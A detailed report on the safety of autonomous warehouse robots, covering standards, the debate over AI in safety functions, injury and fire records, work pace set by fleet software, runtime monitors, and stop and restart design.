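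ISO (2025) excludes hazards that arise from mobility when a robot arm is combined with a driverless truck or mobile platform. A company that buys a certified arm and a certified vehicle therefore still has to assess the two together. For example, the arm may reach past the vehicle's protective field and hit someone whose legs are outside it.

The R15.08 series is the American standard for industrial mobile robots. ANSI says the 2026 version of Part 1 has no technical differences from the 2020 text. Part 2 covers fleets. A3 (2026) published Part 3 on 23 April 2026, and it calls for users to manage changes both to the robots and to the place where they operate. If a site moves its racks, for instance, the old risk assessment may no longer be valid, even if no robot's software has changed.

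### The case against AI in the safety layer

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, from July 2026, accepts that AI can improve routing and navigation but argues that it should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker. Its author, Michael Bearman, has worked on both robots and their rules. SupplyChainBrain interviewed him about R15.08 as chief administrative officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics. The argument depends on three premises:

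1. People must be able to demonstrate how reliable a safety function is, including what it does when something fails.
2. Nobody can yet demonstrate this for learned software, because nobody fully understands how it will behave in unusual situations.
3. A separate, simple layer with fixed rules for distance, speed and emergencies is enough to protect people.

Even if all three are true, they only support keeping AI out of the safety function for now. To support "never", the article would have to give a reason why nobody could ever demonstrate that learned software is reliable, and it doesn't.

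The demand for evidence is the easiest premise to defend, because a warehouse can try out a routing rule and go back to the old one if deliveries slow down, but it can't wait for injuries to find out that its collision protection is poor. But a safety function can have well-documented reliability and still detect very little. Kindermann (2025) discusses this problem in terms of blame in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk after an accident. He suggests that he might one day have to justify leaving AI out instead, if it would have prevented the accident.

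His point narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. It is reasonable to require evidence of reliability for any function that people depend on. But a site that required the same evidence for every additional sensor might reject one that would have prevented injuries.

### Showing that learned software is reliable

The fullest official treatment of the second premise is TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in January 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), says that the behaviour of functions based on machine learning is difficult to explain and their performance is difficult to guarantee. A model is incorrect if its training data leaves out important cases, and new data can make this worse by drawing the model towards common events and away from rare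 ones. If the model keeps learning in service, its behaviour also moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

The usual reliability figures don't fit a trained model's errors well. They describe parts that wear out or break at random, where a second scanner can take over from a faulty one. A trained model that misses a crouching worker in dim light may miss every worker in that position, even though nothing is broken, and a second copy of the model would make the same mistake.

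Testing could provide a different kind of evidence, but it takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The 200 robots at the invented site would need two and a half years to accumulate those hours. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, they would need 25 years.

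A very large operator could collect useful evidence from its robots' driving if it counted encounters with people rather than hours. Amazon's million robots could in principle drive 3 million hours in three hours, but this would prove very little because nobody would step in front of a robot in most of those hours. The driving would also have to cover different floors, lighting and clothing, and a substantial change to the model would mean starting again.

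The dangerous mistake for a detection model is missing a person who is there, which can happen even in software that never invents anything. If the model reports a person who isn't there, the robot makes an unnecessary stop. EHS Today compares the danger to a chatbot making up facts, which is not a good comparison for this reason.

The second premise is also too broad. The ISO/IEC draft classifies AI technology by how far it can comply with existing safety standards. Where a known scientific relationship connects a model's inputs to its outputs, the model can be transparent and complete enough to demonstrate that it meets the requirements. Kindermann mentions a view that AI may already be justified in some applications whose inputs are simpler than a self-driving car's. The premise is most convincing for recognising people in camera images of a changing warehouse, the task that matters most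 here.

### What a simple layer misses

The third premise is the weakest, because a scanner that watches one flat plane can miss a lot:

- **Above and below the plane.** SICK warns that people may crawl under a protective field if the plane is more than 30 centimetres above the floor. A horizontal plane near the floor also misses a raised fork or the overhanging end of a load.
- **Narrow objects.** At the S300 Mini's coarsest resolution, 70 millimetres, the beams may pass on either side of an ankle if the scanner is too low.
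- **Shiny objects.** *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a test with a thin chrome pipe, standing in for the leg of a charcoal grill, which even safety scanners find hard to detect.
- **Close to the robot.** SICK's scanner has a zone 5 centimetres wide in front of its cover that needs separate protection, and there may be blind areas beside the vehicle, depending on where the scanner sits.

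Collision protection can't deal with every hazard. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident in New Jersey that no protective field would have prevented, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent.

People also often have to work inside the field. At a picking station, a robot with a 1.9-metre field would stop before it reached the worker it was serving, so the site has to slow the robot down and use a shorter field. At 0.3 metres per second, with the reaction time and normal braking used above, the robot needs only about 14 centimetres to stop. It can then approach closely, but the shorter field leaves less room for error, and someone standing between the robot and a fixed rack has no room to step back.

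Simple devices can cover some of these gaps. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists pressure-sensitive bumpers, proximity sensors, audible alarms and emergency-stop devices among its measures. A bumper doesn't need to recognise an obstacle, but it acts only after contact, so the robot has to be moving slowly when it touches someone. A second scanner on the opposite corner can cover the sides and back. SICK also suggests plates or frames that keep people out of areas the scanner can't see.

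*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) proposes three further methods for monitoring the area close to a robot. The simplest projects a stripe of laser light and raises an alert when something interrupts it. The second estimates an object's height from how far the light shifts, and the third, the most complex, uses computer vision to detect the object. The first method is the closest to a conventional protective field because it only has to determine whether the stripe is interrupted.

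The third premise is more plausible if the "simple layer" means several devices, lower speeds and a well-designed floor, not a single scanner. Some hazards would remain, because a bumper can't detect a worker's arm before contact and a scanner can't predict that someone on a ladder is about to step down. Software that recognises people and their movements might help in those cases, but none of the evidence here shows how much it would reduce injuries.

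### Adding AI without depending on it

A robot can use learned software for extra protection without relying on it for the basic stop. The software may slow or stop the robot when a camera detects a person, but it can't cancel a stop, shorten a protective field or raise the speed limit. If the software misses someone, the scanner and brakes still work as they would without it. This arrangement addresses most of EHS Today's objection while keeping the benefit Kindermann has in mind.

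False alarms from the extra protection stop robots unnecessarily, and a robot stopped in a narrow aisle can delay many others. Workers may also come to rely on robots slowing down early and step out in front of them more often. The basic layer would then have to act more often when the camera fails to recognise someone.

Standards have only recently begun to cover AI as part of the safety function. *AI at work* (2021) reported that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, did not yet account for the specific features of AI. At its lowest safety level, the standard neither recommended nor advised against using AI to correct errors. A 2020 international overview of trustworthy AI referred readers to conventional devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions, and offered no alternative to them.

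TR 5469 goes further, covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements for products. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as setting requirements for the same three uses. BSI says that the text applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and that it includes specific details on machine learning.

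The series was still in preparation when voting and comments on Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 10 April 2026, according to a listing of the ISO/IEC project. There seems to be no record of final publication since. Once the series is published, manufacturers will have an agreed set of requirements, but they will still have to produce evidence for each model and each use.

Until then, a buyer can ask what performance level the stop meets with every learned component switched off. At the invented site, the engineers could turn off the cameras and recheck each protective field with the heaviest load and the weakest braking. If a field was too short, the site would have been relying on the cameras for basic protection.

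## Injuries and fires on record

Warehouse robots can harm people in three ways. A robot can strike someone, a robot or its charger can start a fire, and the flow of work can wear people down through fast, repeated movements. Collision scanners can prevent many strikes, but not charger fires or strains. Amazon says strains and sprains from repetitive motion, awkward postures or heavy lifting make up more than half of its recordable injuries, those needing more than basic first aid.

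### A worker struck by a second vehicle

At 9:30 a.m. on 12 June 2021, an employee was working on an automated guided vehicle (AGV) when another AGV approached and struck his leg with its forks. He went to hospital with a broken leg. The account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which summarises a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) record. It gives no location and no reason for the second vehicle's failure to stop.

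A protective field is meant to prevent this kind of accident. The forks may have reached beyond the field, someone may have set the field too short, or a part may have failed. None of these faults depends on how a vehicle chooses its route. If the record uses "AGV" in the strict sense, both vehicles were following fixed paths. An AMR with the same forks and field could also have hit him. It might also have treated the stopped vehicle as an obstacle and driven around it, through the space where he was standing.

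Sending a second vehicle towards where somebody is working on the first is a work decision that the software for either kind of vehicle can make. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone had told the software that he was there. A single case also can't show how often such accidents happen, and there seems to be no public count of people struck per hour of robot driving.

### The fires at Andover and Erith

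The British online grocer Ocado lost its warehouse in Andover to a fire in February 2019. Robots there ran on rails across the top of a grid of storage bins, and central software directed them. Ocado traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit, which ignited a robot's plastic lid.

Autonomous choice probably made no difference to the Andover fire. The charging schedule determines which robot is at a faulty charger, but the charger would be just as faulty under a fixed timetable. Frequent short charges connect robots to chargers more often, which could give a fault more chances to start a fire, but nothing in Ocado's explanation suggests that this contributed.

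The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse in July 2021 is harder to judge. Ocado said it started after three robots collided on the grid, but there seems to be no public account of why. The software may have sent two robots to the same place at the same time, which would make its decisions the cause. Or the plan may have been sound, and a robot may have slipped, lost power or stopped in the wrong position. Those faults can also cause collisions between vehicles on fixed tracks that cross, although routes that cross all over a grid create many more places where robots can collide.

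A scanner that protects people on a warehouse floor would not have prevented either fire. The charger fault involved no collision, and the robots at Erith hit each other in an area where people don't normally walk.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strains

The main evidence on wear to workers' bodies comes from *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), a study in *ILR Review*. It compared Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots. The centres with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

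*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), published by Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, defines severe injuries as those that caused people to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, often put people on lighter duties without any absence. It reports that the increase in non-severe injuries was especially marked around Amazon's Prime Day summer sale and the winter holidays.

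The study drew partly on records from more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). But SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which describes an earlier working paper, gives more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020.

The news organisation Reveal also found higher injury rates at robotic centres. GeekWire reports that Reveal used Amazon's internal weekly injury records from more than 150 warehouses, again for 2016 to 2019. The close match suggests that Burtch and colleagues used some of the same records, so the two results are probably not independent.

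Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on the mix before the robots arrive. If a conventional centre has S severe and N non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the study's percentages imply:

change in total = 0.77 × N − 0.40 × S

Robots raise the total injury rate if light-duty injuries at a conventional centre are more than about half as common as injuries that cause missed work. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, reports that Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites had 2.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers that caused missed work in 2020, and 3.3 that led to light duty. If a conventional centre had those rates, a robotic one would have about 1.6 and 5.8, and the total would rise by a quarter, from 5.9 to 7.4. This is a rough illustration, because the 2020 rates already mix sites with and without robots.

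"Non-severe" injuries can still keep people from their normal work. According to the coalition's figures, workers at Amazon's US sites spent about 1.7 million days on light duty in 2024, eight times the 210,000 days they spent away from work.

### Why robots might cause strains

In a conventional warehouse, pickers walk to the shelves. When robots bring the shelves to them, pickers walk less and do less heavy lifting, but they stand in one place and repeat the same reach. Burtch and colleagues propose that injuries rise because the remaining work is less varied and faster, and they attribute at least part of the increase to the pace.

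Reveal found that workers in traditional warehouses had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic centres had to handle as many as 400 (Carrier Management, 2020). At the higher rate, a worker has 9 seconds per item instead of 36. Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at OSHA, told Reveal that injuries would increase if workers had to lift or move products faster to keep up with robots.

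Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic centres found the job less physically exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as those at conventional centres. Nobody verified the posts, and people who write about their jobs online may not be typical. But the posts are consistent with the injury figures, because a job can be less tiring overall and still overload one shoulder.

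The peaks at busy times are also consistent with pace causing injuries, since the robots are the same in a sale week but the work is faster. *Failure to Deliver* counts 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon's US sites in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. However, these counts aren't adjusted for the number of workers or their hours. More people working longer hours would produce more injuries even at an unchanged pace, and tired or newly hired workers may get hurt more easily.

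Robotic and conventional centres can also differ in what they store. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), explains that Amazon separates smaller items from larger ones, and that the centres for smaller items are the ones that may use robots. Lighter goods could reduce severe injuries on their own, so a comparison has to account for them. Even a comparison that did so perfectly would measure only the combined effect of robots, workstations, staffing, targets and software.

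The data also end years before Amazon announced DeepFleet and come from a period when the company's mobile robots mostly carried shelves inside restricted areas. A buyer today can't use them to judge whether one fleet manager is safer for pickers than another.

### Why the other figures seem to conflict

According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's US warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. But the coalition counts an injury as serious if it leads to missed work or light duty, so its rates include injuries from both of the study's categories.

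The same definition explains an apparent contradiction in the findings on robots. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* quotes an earlier report by the coalition, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at its other sites. The 40% fall in severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues reported is compatible with this, because a large increase in light-duty cases can outweigh it. Infobae mentions a smaller gap of 28%, which Senator Bernie Sanders, in a letter to Amazon, attributed to the company's internal data.

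Amazon reports that from 2019 to 2025, its worldwide rate of recordable injuries fell by 43% and its rate of injuries that caused missed work fell by 70%. The coalition's breakdown of Amazon's US data shows how both sides can be right. Between 2020 and 2024, injuries that caused missed work fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while those that led to light duty rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The work may have become less dangerous in some ways but more wearing. Amazon may also have given lighter jobs to injured people who would once have stayed at home, which would lower the rate of missed work without preventing any injury.

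The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. The coalition measures from 2020 and finds that the total US injury rate fell by about 10% by 2024, from 6.6 to 6.0. Amazon measures from 2019 and reported a 28% reduction in the US by 2023. If both count roughly the same sites, the 2019 rate was about 9, and much of the improvement happened in 2020. During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly.

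| Source | Injuries counted | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | Missed work | Robotic and conventional Amazon centres | 40% fewer |
| Burtch and colleagues | Less severe, often light duty | Robotic and conventional Amazon centres | 77% more |
| Strategic Organizing Center | Missed work or light duty | Amazon and other US warehouses, 2024 | 5.9 and 3.0 per 100 workers |
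| Senate HELP Committee | All recorded injuries | Amazon warehouses and the industry average, 2023 | Over 30% more |
| Amazon | More than basic first aid | Amazon worldwide, 2019 and 2025 | 43% lower |
| Amazon | Missed work | Amazon worldwide, 2019 and 2025 | 70% lower |

Amazon and the coalition also disagree about which industry average to use. Amazon compares its warehouses with establishments that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own average 1,400. The coalition objects that Amazon accounts for 79% of the jobs in that group, so the company is largely comparing itself with itself. The objection is strong, although a comparison with small warehouses would also be misleading if large sites do different work.

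None of these figures isolates the effect of the fleet's decisions. The comparisons with other companies include Amazon sites without robots, and the worldwide trend reflects every change Amazon made in six years. Comparing robotic and conventional centres is more informative, but it can't separate the effect of the robots from that of the software that assigns their work. Separating them would require a trial that changed only the dispatching rule at a site and kept the same robots, staff and targets, and nobody seems to have published one.

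### The dispute over speed

The Senate report argues that Amazon knew its required pace was injuring people. Its main evidence is Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. The project team found that two pandemic measures, the pause in discipline for slow work and additional time off, lowered the risk of injury, and it asked Amazon to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. Two years later the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed a slower pace for the roles it had studied. Amazon rejected that proposal too.

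A separate team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury increased. Amazon tested a way of keeping pickers below that number and decided not to adopt it.

Amazon disputes this account. It says that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed, that it never used the project's paper, and that the Elderwand pilot, which used forced breaks, was ineffective. It also cites a Washington State case in which a judge heard six weeks of testimony, including evidence about Soteria. According to Amazon, the judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal.

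The ruling counts in Amazon's favour, but the pace could still have been hazardous even though this wasn't proved. The Senate staff relied heavily on workers who chose to come forward and on 285 documents from Amazon, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. Soteria would be the most useful evidence for this question if its methods were sound, because it looked at discipline and time off, which a company can change without changing its robots. Outsiders can't judge those methods without the full analysis.

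Amazon's broadest argument is that speed can't be causing injuries, because injuries have fallen while deliveries have become faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting out steps in between. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast pickers have to move, and the argument doesn't test whether working faster causes injuries.

In December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced a settlement that requires Amazon to strengthen ergonomic protections at the covered sites. IBTimes UK notes that the settlement included no finding that Amazon was liable or that robots had caused the hazards.

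### How a fleet sets people's pace

Assigning jobs to robots also affects how fast the people they serve must work. Suppose all 1,200 hourly jobs at the invented site bring shelves to 12 picking stations, and the worker at each station takes three items from every shelf. A shelf arrives at each station every 36 seconds, and each worker handles 300 items an hour. If two workers go home and the fleet manager divides the same flow among the other ten, a shelf arrives every 30 seconds and each worker handles 360 items an hour. Over eight hours, that is 480 more reaches per person. The scanners would not respond to this change because no robot has come closer to anyone.

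The software can do this without being told to speed people up. The task score used earlier for this site subtracts points for every robot already queuing at a station. If any station can take a given shelf, the score favours the one with the shortest queue, which is often the fastest worker's. She then gets more shelves because she cleared the last ones quickly. An engineer would see a sensible rule for avoiding queues and might not think of it as a safety decision.

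Pressure to hurry comes from the flow of robots combined with what managers expect. A queue doesn't force anyone to hurry if the site lets robots wait. Amazon says it bases its performance expectations on what a site's team actually accomplishes in a given week. Under such a rule, a faster flow can raise output, and the higher output can then become the new expectation.

The pace of work was a hazard long before robots chose their own routes. The title of Burtch and colleagues' study alludes to a 1950s television comedy in which two women can't keep up with the chocolates on a conveyor belt. A belt makes no decisions, so a fixed-path system can wear people down in the same way. Unlike a belt, which runs at one speed that everybody can see, a fleet manager can give each person a different pace and change it from minute to minute.

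### Quota laws and the Staten Island investigation

By December 2024, four US states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about any quotas and the penalties for missing them, according to the Senate HELP Committee. A proposed federal law would also ban quotas that prevent workers from following safety rules or using the bathroom.

New York's lawmakers approved the Warehouse Worker Protection Act in 2023 and the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Program in 2025. The program requires employers to identify and reduce the risk of ergonomic injuries. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, where about 6,000 people work, has become the first major test of these rules. On 3 November 2026 the state's Labor Department told the Teamsters union and other groups that it had opened an investigation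 there.

Workers allege in their complaints that Amazon has not given them quotas in writing or submitted the required ergonomic evaluations. One worker wrote that supervisors asked for 150 units an hour, while managers called 250 the "new normal" in internal messages. Amazon says that it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas. The department has confirmed in its letter only that an investigation is open, not that Amazon broke the law. In the reported complaints, workers don't claim that robots set the pace. Any penalty would be small for a company of Amazon's size, since the 2023 act caps fines at $3,000 for each repeat violation.

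A written quota may also not reflect the pace that a fleet creates. At the invented site, the posted target could stay at 300 items an hour while the fleet manager delivered enough shelves for 360. An inspector would need each station's delivery records as well as the posted target to see the difference.

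## Limits, stops and tested changes

A site can cap the number of shelves each station receives per hour so that its fleet manager can't speed up the pickers. If the invented site set the cap at 100 and two pickers went home, the ten remaining stations would still receive 100 shelves an hour each instead of 120. The other 200 shelves an hour would wait until a manager found more staff or accepted the delay.

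Such a cap is an operating limit, which restricts what the fleet manager may decide without a person's approval. It rules out some plans but doesn't choose among the rest, so it works whether the planner is a fixed rule, an optimiser or a trained model. Engineers can also test the limit without understanding how the planner works.

### Checking decisions before they take effect

The software has to check each decision before it sends anything to a robot. The invented site might use these limits:

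| Operating limit | What the software checks | If a decision breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed zones | No route enters a zone while it is closed | The robot takes another route or waits outside |
| Minimum charge | The robot can finish the job, reach a charger and keep 15 points in reserve | Another robot gets the job |
| Rerouting cap | No more than 20 robots, a tenth of the fleet, get new routes in any minute | The robots nearest the obstruction get new routes first |
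| Priority changes | The new priority follows from the agreed scoring formula | The old priority stands until the supervisor approves the change |
| Shelves per station | No station receives more than 100 an hour | The shelf waits |

The rerouting cap slows cascades. Suppose a false report closes an aisle that 60 robots were going to use. Twenty get new routes at once, another 20 after a minute and the last 20 after two minutes. By then a passing robot may have found the aisle clear. If the report is true, the cap causes some delay. The cap can also conflict with another limit. If the supervisor closes the aisle because somebody is hurt there, robots still waiting for a new route have to stop outside it. The site therefore has to rank its limits, with closed zones above the rerouting cap.

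The fleet manager can raise a waiting job's score by the agreed formula without asking the supervisor, who must approve any change to the formula and any order moved up the queue for another reason.

An operating limit, such as a closed zone, isn't normally a safety function, but it becomes one if a mechanic relies on it to keep vehicles away. Unless the manufacturer has shown that the software is reliable, the mechanic needs a barrier or some other proven protection.

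*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested advance checks in a small driving simulation. The vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within a fuel budget, much as a warehouse robot has to avoid closed zones and keep enough charge. The researchers introduced faulty commands, such as one that led through a restricted area. Their monitor predicted the result of each command several steps ahead and substituted a cautious fallback if the vehicle would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission. They ran each method 108 times.

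| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Three that check only driving safety | 0% | 40% to 48% |
| One that checks the mission's current state | 41% | 44% |
| One that predicts driving safety and the mission | 59% | 73% |

The driving-safety monitors detected none of the faults because a vehicle can enter a restricted area without nearly hitting anything. Collision scanners would miss such faults for the same reason. The monitor of the current state detected many faults, but vehicles with it completed no more missions than vehicles with no monitor, because it often reacted too late. Even with the best monitor, vehicles failed to complete more than a quarter of the missions. These results come from simulated cars on three checkpoint layouts, so they don't predict how well such a check would work in a warehouse.

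### Handing over to a simpler planner

If the planner keeps making bad decisions, rejecting them one at a time is not enough. A runtime monitor, software that checks the system while it operates, can then hand control to a simpler planner. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a capable controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

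In a fleet, the capable part of a Simplex design could be a trained model that ranks robots, and the simple part could be priority inheritance, whose guarantee engineers can check against the site's map. This is an extrapolation, because most work on Simplex concerns the control of single machines. Nesti and colleagues, for example, tested their version on a pendulum and a small rover.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the system safe, or make it safe again, within defined conditions. It can perform worse than the planner it replaces, and the loss can be large. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation of 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, the fleet reached 76% fewer goals with priority inheritance than with learned rankings, so a site with a similar layout might have to park some robots before switching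 to the backup.

The backup must also be able to recover from the situation in which it takes over. In a narrow lane, for example, a planner that can't make robots reverse has to take over before two of them enter from opposite ends. Control engineers use the term "region of attraction" for the set of states from which a controller will recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a cautious estimate of this region restricts the capable controller more than necessary. Their system for mobile robots has several backup controllers and works out the safe region for the current conditions, which gives the capable controller more freedom. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults.

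The monitor has to allow for the time the handover takes. Suppose the backup planner can manage at most 25 robots in the packing area, one robot enters every 4 seconds, and detecting the problem and switching planners takes 12 seconds. Three more robots enter during that time, and two others may be too close to the entrance to stop. The monitor therefore has to start the handover before the area holds more than 20 robots.

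A backup planner is of little use if it has the same fault as the main one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. An error in a shared map, for example, would affect both planners. Only one planner may command the fleet at a time, and a planner taking over must start from the robots' actual positions and the reservations they still hold.

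Switching back to the trained model needs its own rule because, as Nesti and colleagues warn, alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The invented site could switch away from the trained model when an area holds 20 robots, and return to it only after the area has held fewer than 12 for five minutes. Without this gap, one robot entering and leaving the area could make the site switch planners repeatedly.

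### Stopping a robot, a zone or the fleet

If a different planner won't solve the problem, the supervisor may have to stop some of the robots. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute stop at the invented site, where each robot normally takes a new job every ten minutes.

| What stops | Suitable for | Jobs delayed directly | New problem it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | A fault or a shifted load | About 1 | The robot blocks an aisle |
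| A zone with 20 robots | A spill or an injured person | About 20 | Queues form at the edge of the zone |
| The whole fleet | A wrong map or a fault in shared software | About 200 | Robots stop in doorways, and the restart is slow |

Stopping more robots isn't always safer. A fleet-wide stop for one spill would leave 180 other robots standing wherever they were. But stopping only the robots may not be enough if a conveyor keeps pushing goods towards them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), therefore requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment when leaving it running would be dangerous.

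A stop sent over the wireless network may not arrive. Under VDA's specification, a robot that loses its connection continues to the last point the fleet manager released. If that point is 30 metres away, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to get there. The site can release shorter stretches of route, or have each robot stop when it hasn't received a signal for a set time. The Machinery Regulation requires this automatic stop for remote-controlled machines where driving on could be dangerous. The robot's scanner and onboard emergency-stop button should work without the network.

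Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

| Category | Power to the motors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | The brakes engage at once and the robot halts abruptly |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | A robot with a tall load slows down smoothly before its brakes lock |
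| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | A robot holds its position at a picking station |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction but doesn't number the categories. A normal stop ends with the power off, while an "operational stop" may leave it on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. These rules don't apply to travelling, for which the Regulation has separate braking requirements, so on a robotic forklift they would cover the mast but not the wheels.

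### Choosing a safe state for each task

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks, so engineers should approve in advance how a robot may leave each task. This also applies when the robot is working properly, since a supervisor may withdraw permission for a job partway through.

A general stop can be the wrong response to an alarm because some robots may be on fire escape routes. If 160 robots are working and each crosses an escape route six times an hour for five seconds, an average of 1.3 robots are on the routes at any moment. An immediate stop would leave them there with their brakes locked.

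When a fire alarm sounds, a better safe state is for robots to wait at a marked place beside the route. Robots already crossing an exit continue to the other side, and no others enter. In normal operation, a robot should start to cross only if there is free space for it on the other side. Its scanner must still stop it if someone is in the way, which may leave it blocking the exit. People therefore need a way to release its brakes and push it clear.

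A raised load creates a different problem. If a forklift loses power with a pallet four metres up, the pallet must not drop. Lowering it automatically could crush somebody underneath. The Machinery Regulation prohibits held pieces from falling after a power or network failure. For a robot putting a pallet on a rack, the safe state changes during the job:

| Point in the job | Safe state |
|---|---|
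| Driving with the pallet low | Stop smoothly, then lock the brakes |
| Raising the pallet | Stop the wheels and hold the pallet at its current height |
| Pallet halfway into the rack | Hold everything still until a person has looked |
| Pallet on the rack, forks still under it | Withdraw the forks if the space behind is clear, then lower them |

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such plans by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved response. Random tests can miss short steps. If a job takes 60 seconds and the pallet is halfway into the rack for three of them, engineers need 59 tests for a 95% chance of testing that step at least once, so they should also test it deliberately.

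Cutting the power to a humanoid robot can cause an accident, because a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in the article that one could fall over and crush somebody. Makers say they know of nobody killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but few of these robots work close to people yet. The company Agility's robots, for example, work in a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

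If a humanoid robot can still balance, it can put down its load, kneel or sit, and then switch off. This is a category 1 stop that takes several seconds. The founder of Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Mint reports no independent test of this. A site would still have to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting the robot's upper body on a heavy wheeled base, which is the simpler choice for a warehouse with a flat floor.

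### The missing standard for balancing robots

There is no international safety standard yet for industrial robots that fall over without power. ISO 3691-4 and ISO 10218 have gaps, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites, according to BSI's notice of a proposal for such a standard.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels, in workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Part 2 will cover how companies build these robots into a working application.

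In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, gives about May 2028 as the target for publishing the standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part in the work. DIN lists a planned European version. ISO is also working on ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that are neither trucks nor balancing machines.

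China's first six national standards for humanoids will apply sooner, from 1 April 2027, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in Beijing's city newspaper, 北京日报. They include a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and a common simulation for comparing robots from different makers. The speed limit would make collisions less forceful, but it doesn't address robots that fall while standing still.

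### Restarting

People often enter the robots' area because something has stopped, so the restart can be more dangerous than the stop. A worker may be kneeling behind a rack to free a jammed wheel when the fleet manager detects that the route is clear and restarts the robots.

The Machinery Regulation generally lets a machine restart only when a person deliberately operates a control, but it makes an exception for automatic operation if restarting causes no hazard. A robot that stopped because somebody walked past could therefore drive on by itself once its detection field has been clear for a few seconds. It shouldn't restart by itself after an emergency stop, a fault or the closure of a zone. Releasing an emergency-stop button may permit a restart but not cause one, so a person has to start the robot separately.

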